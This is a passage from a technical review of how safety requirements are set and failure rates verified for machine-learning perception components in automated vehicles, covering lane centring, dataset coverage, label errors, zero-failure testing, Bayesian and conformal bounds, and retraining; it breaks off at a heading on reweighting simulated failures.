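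The first requirement in the chain, that the car "shall stop", also sets no tolerated failure rate, so the limit of one frame in five can't come from a safety target. Gauerhof and colleagues base it on the camera's frame rate and on downstream software that ignores changes lasting a single frame. Five of their data requirements specify a "sufficient" range of something, but without a target nobody can say what is sufficient.

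### Lane centring, with numbers

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rate. The car in the study stays in the middle of a 3.7-metre highway lane at 31 m/s, using a model that finds the lane markings in camera images. The hazard is leaving the lane or colliding.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leaves the safe area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
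| Perception | Error in sideways position exceeds 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row with a probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Fills in missing markings from earlier frames for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |
| Model | Mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

The upper rows are easy to follow. The car is 1.8 metres wide, so it has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, and an error of 0.66 metres uses up most of that. The requirements for the model are more problematic.

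Shahbeigi and colleagues first calculate that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then lower the required accuracy to 0.889, citing other safeguards in the system and validation results. The lower figure allows about four times as many errors, and they give no calculation to support it. They still base the recall and precision limits on the 2.7% error rate.

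The 2.7% figure is also doubtful. To allow for errors that persist, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the chance of failure grows by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame, and they require the probability of failing in all 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Setting the product of the 143 per-frame probabilities equal to that limit gives a starting value of 0.027. But the per-frame probability then exceeds 1 by about the 75th frame, so the product is meaningless.

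Another limit allows the model to report no lane marking in up to 79.8% of frames. This limit corresponds to a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 94 blank frames in a row, assuming independent frames. But worn paint would blank out many frames together. Even with independent frames, the calculation treats a probability per run as a rate per hour. If 94 frames last 0.94 seconds, the camera takes 360,000 frames an hour, and a run can begin at any of them. Such runs would then occur about once in 23,000 hours, while the whole vehicle is allowed only one failure in 100 million hours.

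The last row has the wrong unit, since mean squared error is in square metres. A value of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres allowed for perception.

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the requirements on the dataset to future work, so their chain does not reach the examples. They propose a way to extend it, in which the team starts with one narrow set of conditions, such as sunshine, and adds others, such as rain, until together they cover everything in the operational design domain that could affect the model. The team records what it leaves out, such as air temperature, and why. Their chain has more visible faults than the one for the crossing, mainly because it contains numbers that a reader can check.

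### Finding conditions that nobody listed

A dataset can be complete only with respect to a list of conditions, and developers tend to list the ones they have already thought of. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted a method from the chemical industry to identify conditions more systematically. They divided the path from scene to output into seven places where information can be lost, including the light sources, the air, the objects and the camera. For each place they listed parameters, such as the brightness of a light or the transparency of the air. They combined every parameter with 17 guide words, such as "no", "more", "part of", "faster" and "behind", and asked what each combination could mean. "More" applied to the brightness of a light suggests overexposed objects, and "where else" suggests light that reaches the camera from an unexpected direction.

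The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. Some combinations have no sensible meaning and others have several. After a year's work, the experts had 947 entries. To check a dataset, a team defines the task and operating conditions, discards the entries that cannot apply, and searches the images for examples of the rest. Any remaining entry without a matching image is a gap in the dataset.

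Zendel and colleagues tested the list on stereo vision and found that six algorithms did clearly worse on the listed hazards than on average. Zendel (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, found the same tendency with nine algorithms and five datasets. So the entries describe difficult conditions, at least for stereo vision. The list doesn't include frequencies, so a team still has to find out how often each hazard occurs on its roads.

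### Why combinations outgrow the data

Conditions also occur together. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden). That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. The extra rows below add invented conditions.

| Conditions | All combinations | Pairs of values |
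|---|---|---|
| Sign, time, weather, occlusion | 16,856 | 1,107 |
| With 5 distances | 84,280 | 1,432 |
| With 4 states of wear as well | 337,120 | 1,712 |
| With 6 kinds of background as well | 2,022,720 | 2,156 |

With three more conditions, a dataset of a million images could not hold even one example of each combination. Even without those conditions, if all 16,856 combinations were equally common, a team taking images at random would need about 174,000 on average to see every one, because many images would repeat combinations already seen. Real combinations differ enormously in frequency, so finding the rarest would take far more images.

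A common compromise is to cover every pair of values. A single image of a stop sign at night in heavy rain covers three pairs, so a few hundred well-chosen images could cover all 1,107 pairs in the first row. This test finds failures caused by two conditions together but may miss those that require three, such as one that occurs only when a sign is half hidden in light rain at dawn.

Pair coverage also depends on what the list includes. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured pair coverage for a model that marks railway track in images. The test data covered 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7%, but the list did not include fog. Adding artificial fog to the images reduced the model's score for overlap with the true labels from 57.7% to 43.9%.

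They propose a procedure for finding such gaps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as pair coverage, and the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Apply it, and add examples where the data fall short.
3. Run the model on the new examples, and keep those on which it does worse.
4. Repeat with another measure.

Added snow raised the share of stop signs that a recognition model missed from 3.3% to 32.6%. This increase is a good reason to collect images of snow, but the miss rate on the road also depends on how often it snows. If 2% of the frames the vehicle encounters had snow, the overall miss rate would be 0.98 × 3.3% + 0.02 × 32.6%, or about 3.9%. A dataset built to expose failures has to contain a larger share of difficult cases than the vehicle would encounter on the road, so testers must either weight its results by how common each condition is or measure the failure rate on other data.

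The snow was also artificial, added to the images by software. A model may fail on these images because of the pattern the software adds, or succeed on them and then fail in real snow, which covers signs and changes the light. Sahu and Carlan say more research is needed on whether such images can replace collected ones.

### People as the standard

After listing the right conditions, a team has to decide how severe they may get. A requirement to work "in fog" sets no limit, and no component can recognise a car in a completely white image. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, based the limit on human vision. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the component's.

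Hu and colleagues looked for the point at which degrading an image makes people significantly worse at recognising whether it contains a car. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained one. Some images were unaltered, and others had one of eight changes: colour shifts, contrast, blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, compression or random noise. For each change, the researchers collected five answers on each of 1,000 altered images and on each original. They scored how much each change degraded the image from 0 to 1, based on how much visual information survived.

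They derived two requirements. Within the range of alterations that people tolerate, the model's accuracy must not fall below its accuracy on the original images, and its answers must not change more often than they do under the slightest alterations. The tolerated range can differ between the two requirements. For changes in contrast, people's accuracy held up to 0.77, but their individual answers became less stable from 0.28, presumably because some answers improved as others got worse. For frost, the limits were 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for stability.

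None of 13 image-recognition models met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result overstates how poorly they performed. Hu and colleagues added a margin of one percentage point for sampling error, which they calculated from the spread between batches of only 50 images. One widely used network, ResNet50, recognised 99.5% of the originals and 99.1% of the images with tolerable noise. With the same margin, it would have needed more than 100% on the noisy images to pass. The drops in accuracy are more informative than the pass-or-fail results. Accuracy fell by about 0.1 to 0.5 points on ordinary photographs and by up to 8 on a collection of very small, blurry images.

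The method gives developers a reason for choosing a particular severity, and it needs far less human effort than labelling a training set. But the requirements are relative, so a numerical limit on misses is still necessary. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model that recognises one image in three both before and after the change meets the first requirement.

People are also an uncertain standard. A participant who glances at a photograph does not have a driver's time, movement or knowledge of the road, and may tolerate less. The ranges apply only to similar images; the limit for frost, for example, was 0.61 with the small images instead of 0.84. With fewer participants, a real decline is harder to detect, so the tolerated range comes out wider. Where people see badly, as on an unlit road, the method sets no requirement for the component, although the vehicle must still avoid pedestrians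 there. There is also no human baseline for radar.

### When the labels are wrong

All these tests compare the component's output with a label. Suppose the component is allowed to be wrong on one image in 1,000, but 1% of the labels in a 10,000-image test set are wrong. A perfect component would disagree with 100 labels and appear to make ten times as many errors as allowed.

A low score for disagreement would be no better. For yes-or-no answers, let e be the share of wrong labels and d the share of images on which component and label disagree. The true error rate p then satisfies

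|d − e| ≤ p ≤ d + e.

| Measured disagreement | True error rate, with 1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| 1.0% | 0% to 2.0% |
| 2.0% | 1.0% to 3.0% |

If the target error rate is 0.1% and 1% of the test labels are wrong, a component that appears to meet the target must be repeating most of the labellers' mistakes, and its true error rate is at least about nine times the target. This can easily happen if the same people labelled the training data. A component that disagrees with 1% of the test labels may be perfect, or its true error rate may be as high as twenty times the target. No result on this test set can show that the target is met.

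Missing labels are more dangerous still, because they remove the hardest cases from the count. If labellers overlook 20 barely visible pedestrians out of 1,000, and the component misses all 20 plus five of the other 980, its measured miss rate is 0.5% but its true miss rate is 2.5%.

Teams often have experts review the images on which component and label disagree. This removes failures caused by wrong labels but misses cases where the component and label are both wrong in the same way, so someone must also check a random sample of the agreements without seeing the component's output. To be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of these labels are wrong, they need to check about 3,000 and find no errors. For the pedestrian limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ misses per encounter, they would need to check 600 million. Comparison with labels cannot verify targets that low, however many images the team collects.

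Inconsistent labelling conventions matter as well as labelling mistakes. If one labeller marks the middle of a pedestrian 60 cm wide and another marks the edge nearest the road, their labels differ by 30 cm, which is most of the 50 cm error that Gauerhof and colleagues allow the component. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the convention written into the data requirements.

### How specification goes in practice

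Standards leave most of these choices to the developer. Sahu and Carlan note that ISO 21448 requires datasets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, goes further. It defines a dataset life cycle, from requirements and design through verification and validation to maintenance, with a safety analysis of the dataset, but the developer still has to set the numbers.

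Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. One described the textbook method for setting requirements, which starts with a limit such as one collision in a billion hours and divides it among the parts of the system. Another thought it impossible to capture an automated vehicle's behaviour that way, and preferred to start with rough requirements and refine them through road tests.

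Several interviewees could work out how accurate a function needed to be, but not how precise the labels had to be as a result. One explained that this last step depends on how the software works, so the developers have to translate the requirement again, and information is lost in the process. Another could measure the sharpness of an image exactly but not predict how it would affect the model. Coverage was also hard to specify. One interviewee asked how to divide up all the situations involving children, whether by their size in the image or by their surroundings, and how to tell when the data was varied enough.

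Rare cases also confuse the people who label them. Labellers had to mark whether another vehicle was in the same lane as the camera car, and did not know what to answer when the camera car was changing lanes. The labelling team found that clients sometimes set precise, well-written accuracy requirements that nobody could meet with the recordings the clients had supplied.

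## Measuring a failure rate by testing, and how much data it takes

Testers who have suitable examples with sound labels can count how often the component fails on them. The count varies from one sample to the next, so a claim about the failure rate has to be an upper bound, which is a rate that the true one stays below with a stated confidence. The test goes in this order:

1. Choose the unit of a trial (a frame, an encounter or an hour of driving) and write down what counts as a failure.
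2. Draw the trials at random from the operational profile, for example by recording every encounter on the intended routes for some months and picking among them by lot.
3. Fix the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before anyone sees a result.
4. Freeze the model, run it on the trials and count the failures.
5. Calculate the upper bound and compare it with the limit.

### The zero-failure rule

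Suppose a component gets through n independent trials without failing. If its failure probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p if a component with rate p would get through at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is −3.0. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

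| Limit | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 misses per image (no-entry sign detector) | 29 images |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ persistent misses per sign | 20,000 approaches |
| 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour from missed pedestrians | 3 × 10⁸ hours |

One person can collect 29 images in an afternoon. An aircraft passes two no-entry signs per flight, so 20,000 approaches to a sign take 10,000 flights. Ten aircraft flying four times a day would complete those in 250 days. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 342 years to drive the 3 × 10⁸ hours.

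Stating the pedestrian limit per encounter does not shorten the test. With two critical encounters an hour, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter, and the testers need 600 million encounters, which again take 3 × 10⁸ hours. With 20 an hour, the limit is ten times stricter, but encounters happen ten times as often, so the hours stay the same. Testers can shorten the test by counting a more frequent event. If only one miss in ten injures somebody, counting misses instead of injuries cuts the test to 3 × 10⁷ hours. Estimates from near misses and simulation extend this idea.

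### Allowing for some failures

The zero-failure test is the shortest one, but good components often fail it. A detector with half the permitted rate of persistent misses has only a 22% chance of getting through 20,000 approaches without one. Testers who allow a few failures need more approaches, but reject fewer good detectors:

| Failures allowed | Approaches needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
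|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 31,600 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 42,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 70,100 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 113,100 | 77% | Over 99% |

Passing any of the five tests gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. To reduce the risk of failing by bad luck, developers can run a longer test or build a detector that is much better than the limit requires.

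The team has to choose a row in advance. Suppose it plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 31,600 approaches because one failure is allowed in a test of that length. A detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the team keeps extending the test in this way, the probability rises further.

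### Why Pai asks for 26,393 images

Pai calculates a much larger sample for the sign detector than the 29 images above. The detector's true miss rate may be at most 0.124, and its measured rate at most 0.1. Pai takes half of the gap, 0.012, as the permitted error of the measurement, and allows a 0.001 chance that the error is larger. The sample size then follows from Hoeffding's inequality,

n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393,

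where ε is the permitted error and δ the chance of exceeding it.

Much of the difference arises because the two methods serve different purposes. The zero-failure rule gives the number of images in a row that a detector must get right, and a detector that misses one image in 20 would fail that test 77% of the time. Pai's sample has to be large enough to measure a rate near 0.1 precisely. But the inequality also overestimates the sample needed for that purpose. It holds for any quantity with a known range, however its values are distributed, so it has to allow for the largest possible variance, 0.25. At a miss rate of 0.1, the variance is only 0.09. The usual normal approximation to the binomial distribution uses this smaller variance and gives about 6,800 images for the same error and confidence. Pai calls the inequality's figure a pessimistic worst case and suggests the normal approximation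 as an alternative, if its assumptions hold.

The choice of 0.001 for δ is harder to defend. Pai sets it in proportion to the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but that objective is a failure probability, while δ is the acceptable doubt about the measurement, and the two are unrelated. A little over 500 images are enough for 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.124 when the measured rate is at most 0.1. The required number of images ranges from about 500 to 26,393 depending only on what the team wants to claim and which formula it uses, so a test report should state both.

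### Frames that are not separate trials

All of these sample sizes, including Pai's 26,393 images, assume independent trials, and successive images of the same object are not independent.

Suppose testers record 100 approaches to stopped cars, with 55 frames each, and the detector misses the car in 5% of the frames. If r is the correlation between misses in two frames of the same approach and m the number of frames per approach, the recording is worth roughly

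(number of frames) / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent frames. With r = 0.5, the 5,500 frames are worth 196. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is then 7.6%, while testers who treated all the frames as independent would report 5.5%. By the same rule, 12 images of one sign are worth 1.8 independent images, and the sample of 26,393 takes about 14,300 approaches instead of 2,200.

When testers measure how often the system loses an object, each approach to a car counts as one trial. If the system lost none of the 100 cars, the testers can claim a failure rate below 3% per approach, which is 200 times the limit in the sign example. Recording many frames of each approach does not lower this bound.

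Approaches can also depend on each other. An airport with 40 no-entry signs supplies 20,000 approaches quickly, but if the detector cannot recognise one of the signs, it fails on all 500 approaches to that sign. For persistent misses caused by the sign itself, the sample size is 40. The small sample matters less to an operator that only uses this airport, because its aircraft will meet only those 40 signs. Testers can check each sign in every kind of light and weather, and do not have to infer anything about signs they have not seen.

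### The limit on showing very low rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed how little a long record of success proves. Take an assessor who starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate to another and watches a program run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

t / (t + s).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 100 million hours without one is 1 in 10,000. The assessor can be confident only that the program will keep working for periods much shorter than the test.

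Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also found that extrapolating from a program's falling failure rate as developers fix its faults would not reduce the amount of testing enough.

Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to road vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, an automated vehicle has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A fleet of 100 vehicles averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. At that speed, the human rate is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour. The limit for missed pedestrians in the table above is 27 times as strict, so it takes 27 times as long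 to show.

These results limit what a tester can learn from counting whole-system failures alone. They do not show that the system is unsafe or that other evidence is useless. Vaicenavicius and colleagues, for instance, needed far less driving because they measured the component's error rate and the frequency of obstacles separately. Their argument also assumes that a crash requires both an obstacle and an error, which an assessor can check by analysis.

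### Whether a set of images can be a fair sample

Goldman and Tsotsos object to image tests even for modest failure rates, and give their paper the subtitle "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images". Their argument starts from a formula for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ².

Here n is the number of test images, N the number of images the component could ever receive, and σ² the variance of its correctness, which is at most 1/4. The most important term is ρ, the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and the formula reduces to about σ²/n, so the error shrinks as the sample grows. People who assemble a dataset from web searches or convenient drives tend to collect clear, well-lit scenes, which are also the ones the model gets right.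 Nobody can calculate ρ from the test set, because that requires knowing the model's accuracy on the images left out.

Goldman and Tsotsos show that, without any knowledge of ρ, the bound on the error is useless and does not improve with more images. They suppose that ρ is about 0.1, which social scientists consider small, and that the test set contains half of all possible images. The typical error is still up to 5 percentage points, no better than with 100 images drawn at random. If there are 10²⁰ possible images, a team would have to collect 5 × 10¹⁹ of them to reach this accuracy.

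The last step is invalid. The paper's own bound limits ρ² to n/(N − n), so a correlation of 0.1 is possible only if the test set contains at least 1% of all possible images. For a million images out of 10²⁰, ρ is at most 10⁻⁷. Putting 0.1 into the formula for such a test set gives an accuracy error of 50 million percentage points, which is impossible. The figure of half the population therefore does not apply to test sets of realistic size. Their errors may be large or small, depending on how the collectors chose the images.

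The more basic point still holds, as a small example shows. Suppose a detector misses 5% of cars in dry weather and 30% in rain. It rains in 1% of the test frames but in 10% of the frames on the road.

| | Share of rain | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1% | 5.25% |
| Road | 10% | 7.5% |

With a million independent test frames, the testers would report 5.25%, give or take 0.04 points, and be wrong by 2.25 points. More frames of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Goldman and Tsotsos cite evidence that this happens in practice. Well-known image classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers had collected in the same way as the originals. In a survey of people, a non-random sample of 250,000 was no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

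If testers know how often it rains in operation, they can weight the rainy frames in the test set to match. This works only if those frames are typical of rain on the road, and it does not correct for differences that nobody recorded.

Goldman and Tsotsos also concede that some settings allow random samples. A hospital can keep every X-ray it takes in a year and test a model on those, provided that next year's X-rays will be similar and nobody applies the result to other hospitals. An operator of vehicles or trains can likewise sample without listing all possible images, because its cameras receive images in the proportions of the operational profile and it can choose recording times at random. The result then applies only to those routes, in that season, with that camera. The objection is serious for public datasets such as KITTI, on which many of the published miss rates depend, but much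 weaker for recordings from the intended service. It does not affect the zero-failure rule, which requires an impractical number of trials even when they are perfectly random.

### Weighting local failure rates by the operational profile

Ordinary testing learns one bit from each labelled image, namely whether the component was right. Dong and colleagues try to learn more by testing many slightly altered copies of each image. They extend the method of Zhao, Huang and colleagues, which divides the possible inputs into small cells, and write the failure probability as

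λ = Σ Op(i) × λ(i), summed over all cells i,

where Op(i) is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ(i) is the failure rate within that cell. They make each cell smaller than the distance between the closest two known examples with different labels, so that all the inputs in it should have the same correct answer.

They first tried this on synthetic data, in which each input is a point in a square and the model assigns it to one of two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, or 250,000 for the densest data.

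| Data | Error on test points | Estimated failure probability | Published upper bound (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The upper bounds are suspiciously close to the estimates. Dong and colleagues define the bound as the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of its variance, but the published bounds match the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance. Either the listed variances are actually standard deviations, or somebody left out the square root. If the square root was left out, the bounds should be 0.88%, 1.56% and 0.80%.

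Even these are below the test error for the main example and the sparse points. This is a problem because the method assumes that the data follow the operational profile, and the error on test points drawn from that profile is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. A likely reason is that Dong and colleagues give each cell without a labelled example the label that the model predicts most often there, so a model that is wrong throughout the cell counts as right. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where the model has regions of consistent failure, and suggest that people label those cells. Persistent misses also come from these regions.

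The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. A YOLOv3 detector has to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. Each image has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers, which would make far too many cells. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the operational profile from those. They picked some of the collected images at random and measured how often small changes to the pixels made the detector fail.

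In one comparison, a detector trained in the ordinary way had a mean average precision of 0.917 on the test images, while one trained on deliberately disturbed images had 0.854. But the second detector resisted small changes better and had a lower estimated failure probability. In a similar test with a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs, training on disturbed images lowered the precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and the estimates indicated that this could make the detector less reliable overall.

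So the method can reverse the ranking that test scores give, which helps developers choose between models, but it is weaker as evidence for a safety claim. The estimate for the underwater vehicle covers only the neighbourhoods of images already collected, so it doesn't account for objects missing from the data. There was also no target to compare it with. Dong and colleagues suggest deriving one from the performance of human divers and remote operators, but found that such data may not exist.

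The group also points to ways of testing that take less work. Two other teams reduce the number of images people must label by sampling more heavily where the model is likely to be wrong, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. If 90% of the misses occur in the tenth of the images where the detector reports low certainty, most of the labelling effort should go there. A random sample of the remaining images still needs checking, because the detector may persistently miss something while reporting high certainty.

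### Adding justified prior belief

An assessor usually has some belief about the failure rate before testing, perhaps because the developers followed a careful process or an earlier version has a good record. Bayesian methods combine this belief with test results, but they usually require a complete probability distribution over failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts of the distribution that the assessor can justify, and fills in the rest in the way that gives the most pessimistic result.

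Take the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ persistent misses per sign. Suppose the assessor can justify being 80% sure, before the test, that the true rate is at most 10⁻⁵. The detector then passes n independent approaches without a persistent miss. The least favourable belief that fits this statement puts the 80% exactly at 10⁻⁵, and the other 20% just above the limit, where a bad detector has the best chance of getting through the test. The assessor's confidence that the detector meets the limit is therefore at least

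0.8 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.8 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.2 × (1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% at about 11,100 approaches, instead of 20,000 without prior belief. Other starting points give:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ | Approaches needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 21,000 |
| 80% | 11,100 |
| 90% | 5,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test, so the safety claim depends entirely on the reasons for that belief. For an assessor who is 50% sure, the cautious treatment requires more approaches than ignoring the belief.

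A single persistent miss leaves no guaranteed confidence. The belief that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ allows a rate of exactly zero. In the least favourable case, all of the 80% probability is on that value, and one failure rules it out. To continue, the assessor has to defend a further belief, such as that the rate is certainly not below some very small value.

The saving is too small to matter for the hourly limit. An assessor who is 90% sure that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ still needs 83 million hours without an injury to be 95% sure that it is below 10⁻⁸. That prior belief is also hard to justify for a learned component. Dong and colleagues write that an earlier paper extended Kalra and Paddock's calculation to include prior knowledge but did not discuss where to get it. Dong and colleagues intend their own cell-by-cell estimates to supply this knowledge, so the weaknesses of those estimates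 would carry over into the prior.

### Conformal bounds

Pai mentions another approach, by Scheerer, Take and Klamroth (2024), who use conformal prediction to calculate lower bounds on a network's reliability. Conformal prediction is a general method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one without assuming a particular distribution.

Suppose testers record the largest distance error in each of 999 encounters, and a new encounter comes from the same operational profile. Each of the 1,000 encounters is equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that the new encounter's error exceeds all the others is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the distribution of the errors. A developer can use the largest of the 999 errors as the vehicle's safety margin without assuming the normal distribution that the sensor specification IEC TS 62998-1 relies on for its safe ranges.

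The 1 in 1,000 is an average over all the samples of 999 that the testers might have drawn. Their own sample may contain no large error, which would make the margin too small. To be 95% confident in the margin they calculated, they can claim only that later errors exceed it in fewer than 3 encounters in 1,000, the same limit that the zero-failure rule gives. Conformal prediction therefore avoids an assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it needs as much data as the zero-failure rule. Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁸ per encounter would still take hundreds of millions of encounters.

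### Separate estimates for each situation

A failure rate averaged over the whole operational profile can hide a condition in which the component hardly works. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or clear daylight, and keeps a separate estimate for each. The developers run the component in shadow mode, where it processes live data without controlling the vehicle, and use each success or failure to update the estimate for the current situation.

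For a situation with r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2),

and the uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2). Both start from the assumption that success and failure are equally likely, which fades as evidence accumulates. If the vehicle cannot tell which situation it is in, the method splits the observation. With an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of dry weather, a failure counts as 0.8 failures in rain and 0.2 in the dry.

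Herd and colleagues applied this to YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of driving data. These are the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
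| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

People in fog at dawn or dusk make up less than 0.1% of the total, so the detector's sharp drop in performance there has no visible effect on the overall figure. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations into one estimate, weighted by how often each occurs, they again got 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled count. The pooled count's uncertainty was smaller because pooling treated thousands of daylight observations as evidence about performance in fog.

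The detector's performance in fog appears inadequate, although they place the fog result among the cases where performance looks adequate and only the data are lacking. If the detector found 65% of people in fog, as it does in daylight, the chance of finding five or fewer out of 22 would be below 1 in 10,000. This assumes the 22 results are independent, which they may not be, since several people can appear in one foggy image. A team with these results should first restrict operation in fog, then collect more images to find out how bad the problem is.

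Errors in identifying the situation make the estimates too favourable. When Herd and colleagues assigned some evidence from clear days to fog at dawn, the estimate for fog rose quickly because it had so little evidence of its own. They list other limits. The method never discounts old observations, although a component's performance can drift, and it cannot represent a situation nobody defined. Each added condition multiplies the number of situations, which leaves many of them with almost no evidence.

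Estimating the failure rate separately for each situation takes more data. To show that the rate meets the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ in each of ten situations, a team needs 200,000 approaches instead of 20,000. In return, the overall claim depends less on the operational profile, because if every situation meets the limit, the average does too, however often each situation occurs.

### Reusing the test set, and retraining

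At a 95% confidence level, a component exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. Developers who fail a test usually improve the model and try again. If they test 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If they reuse a single test set, the versions tend to fail on the same encounters, so a pass by chance is less likely. But developers who can see those encounters can fit the model to them, which is why Hawkins and colleagues withhold verification data from developers.

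Keeping the test data secret solves most of this with a modest increase in data. Suppose an independent tester allows up to 20 attempts on the same data, stops at the first success, and tells the developers only whether each version passed. The tester divides the 5% equally among the attempts, leaving 0.25% for each. The zero-failure rule becomes n = 6 / p, because ln 0.0025 is −6.0, so 20 attempts need 40,000 approaches instead of the 20,000 needed for one. Once the tester shows the developers a failed encounter, the guarantee no longer holds, and the tester needs new data.

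Retraining creates a different model, which may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly, so the old test results are no longer evidence about the component in use. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive eight hours a day accumulates 240,000 hours a month. At that rate, 3 × 10⁸ hours would take 104 years, and a developer that updates the model every month would have to start again each time. To finish within the month, the operator would need 1.25 million vehicles.

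Recordings are more durable than results. Testers can run the new model on the old sensor data, as long as the camera and its position have not changed and the developers did not use the recordings for training. They can also compare the two models on new recordings that nobody has labelled. The new model can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two disagree, so

P(new model fails) ≤ P(old model fails) + P(the models disagree).

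Suppose the old model passed 40,000 labelled approaches without losing a sign, and the two models then gave the same result on another 40,000 unlabelled approaches. The probability that the old model loses a sign and the probability that the models disagree are then each below 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. Their sum bounds the new model's failure probability, so the new model meets the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ with at least 90% confidence. The testers don't have to label the second set of approaches, but they still have to record it. The comparison also no longer shows that the new model meets the limit if retraining changed the result on even a few approaches, which a worthwhile improvement often does. The testers then have to label the approaches on which the models disagree and count only those where the new model is wrong.

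## Estimating rare harm by simulation and from near misses

A simulator can run encounters faster than real time without endangering anybody, but estimating the probability of a rare crash by counting crashes in random runs takes a great many runs. If a crash has probability p, the relative error of an estimate from N independent runs is about 1/√(N × p). Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes 100/p runs, or 100 million for a probability of 10⁻⁶. The simulator that Czarnecki and Kuwajima used took 54 seconds per run on a desktop computer, so 100 million runs would take 171 years. Showing only that the probability is below 10⁻⁶ would take 3 million runs without a crash, or about five years.

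Testers can shorten the work by making crashes more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards, or by recording near misses and extrapolating from them to crashes. Both approaches depend on assumptions about how often events happen on real roads, and the result's margin of error does not account for mistakes in those assumptions.

### Making failures common and reweighting them

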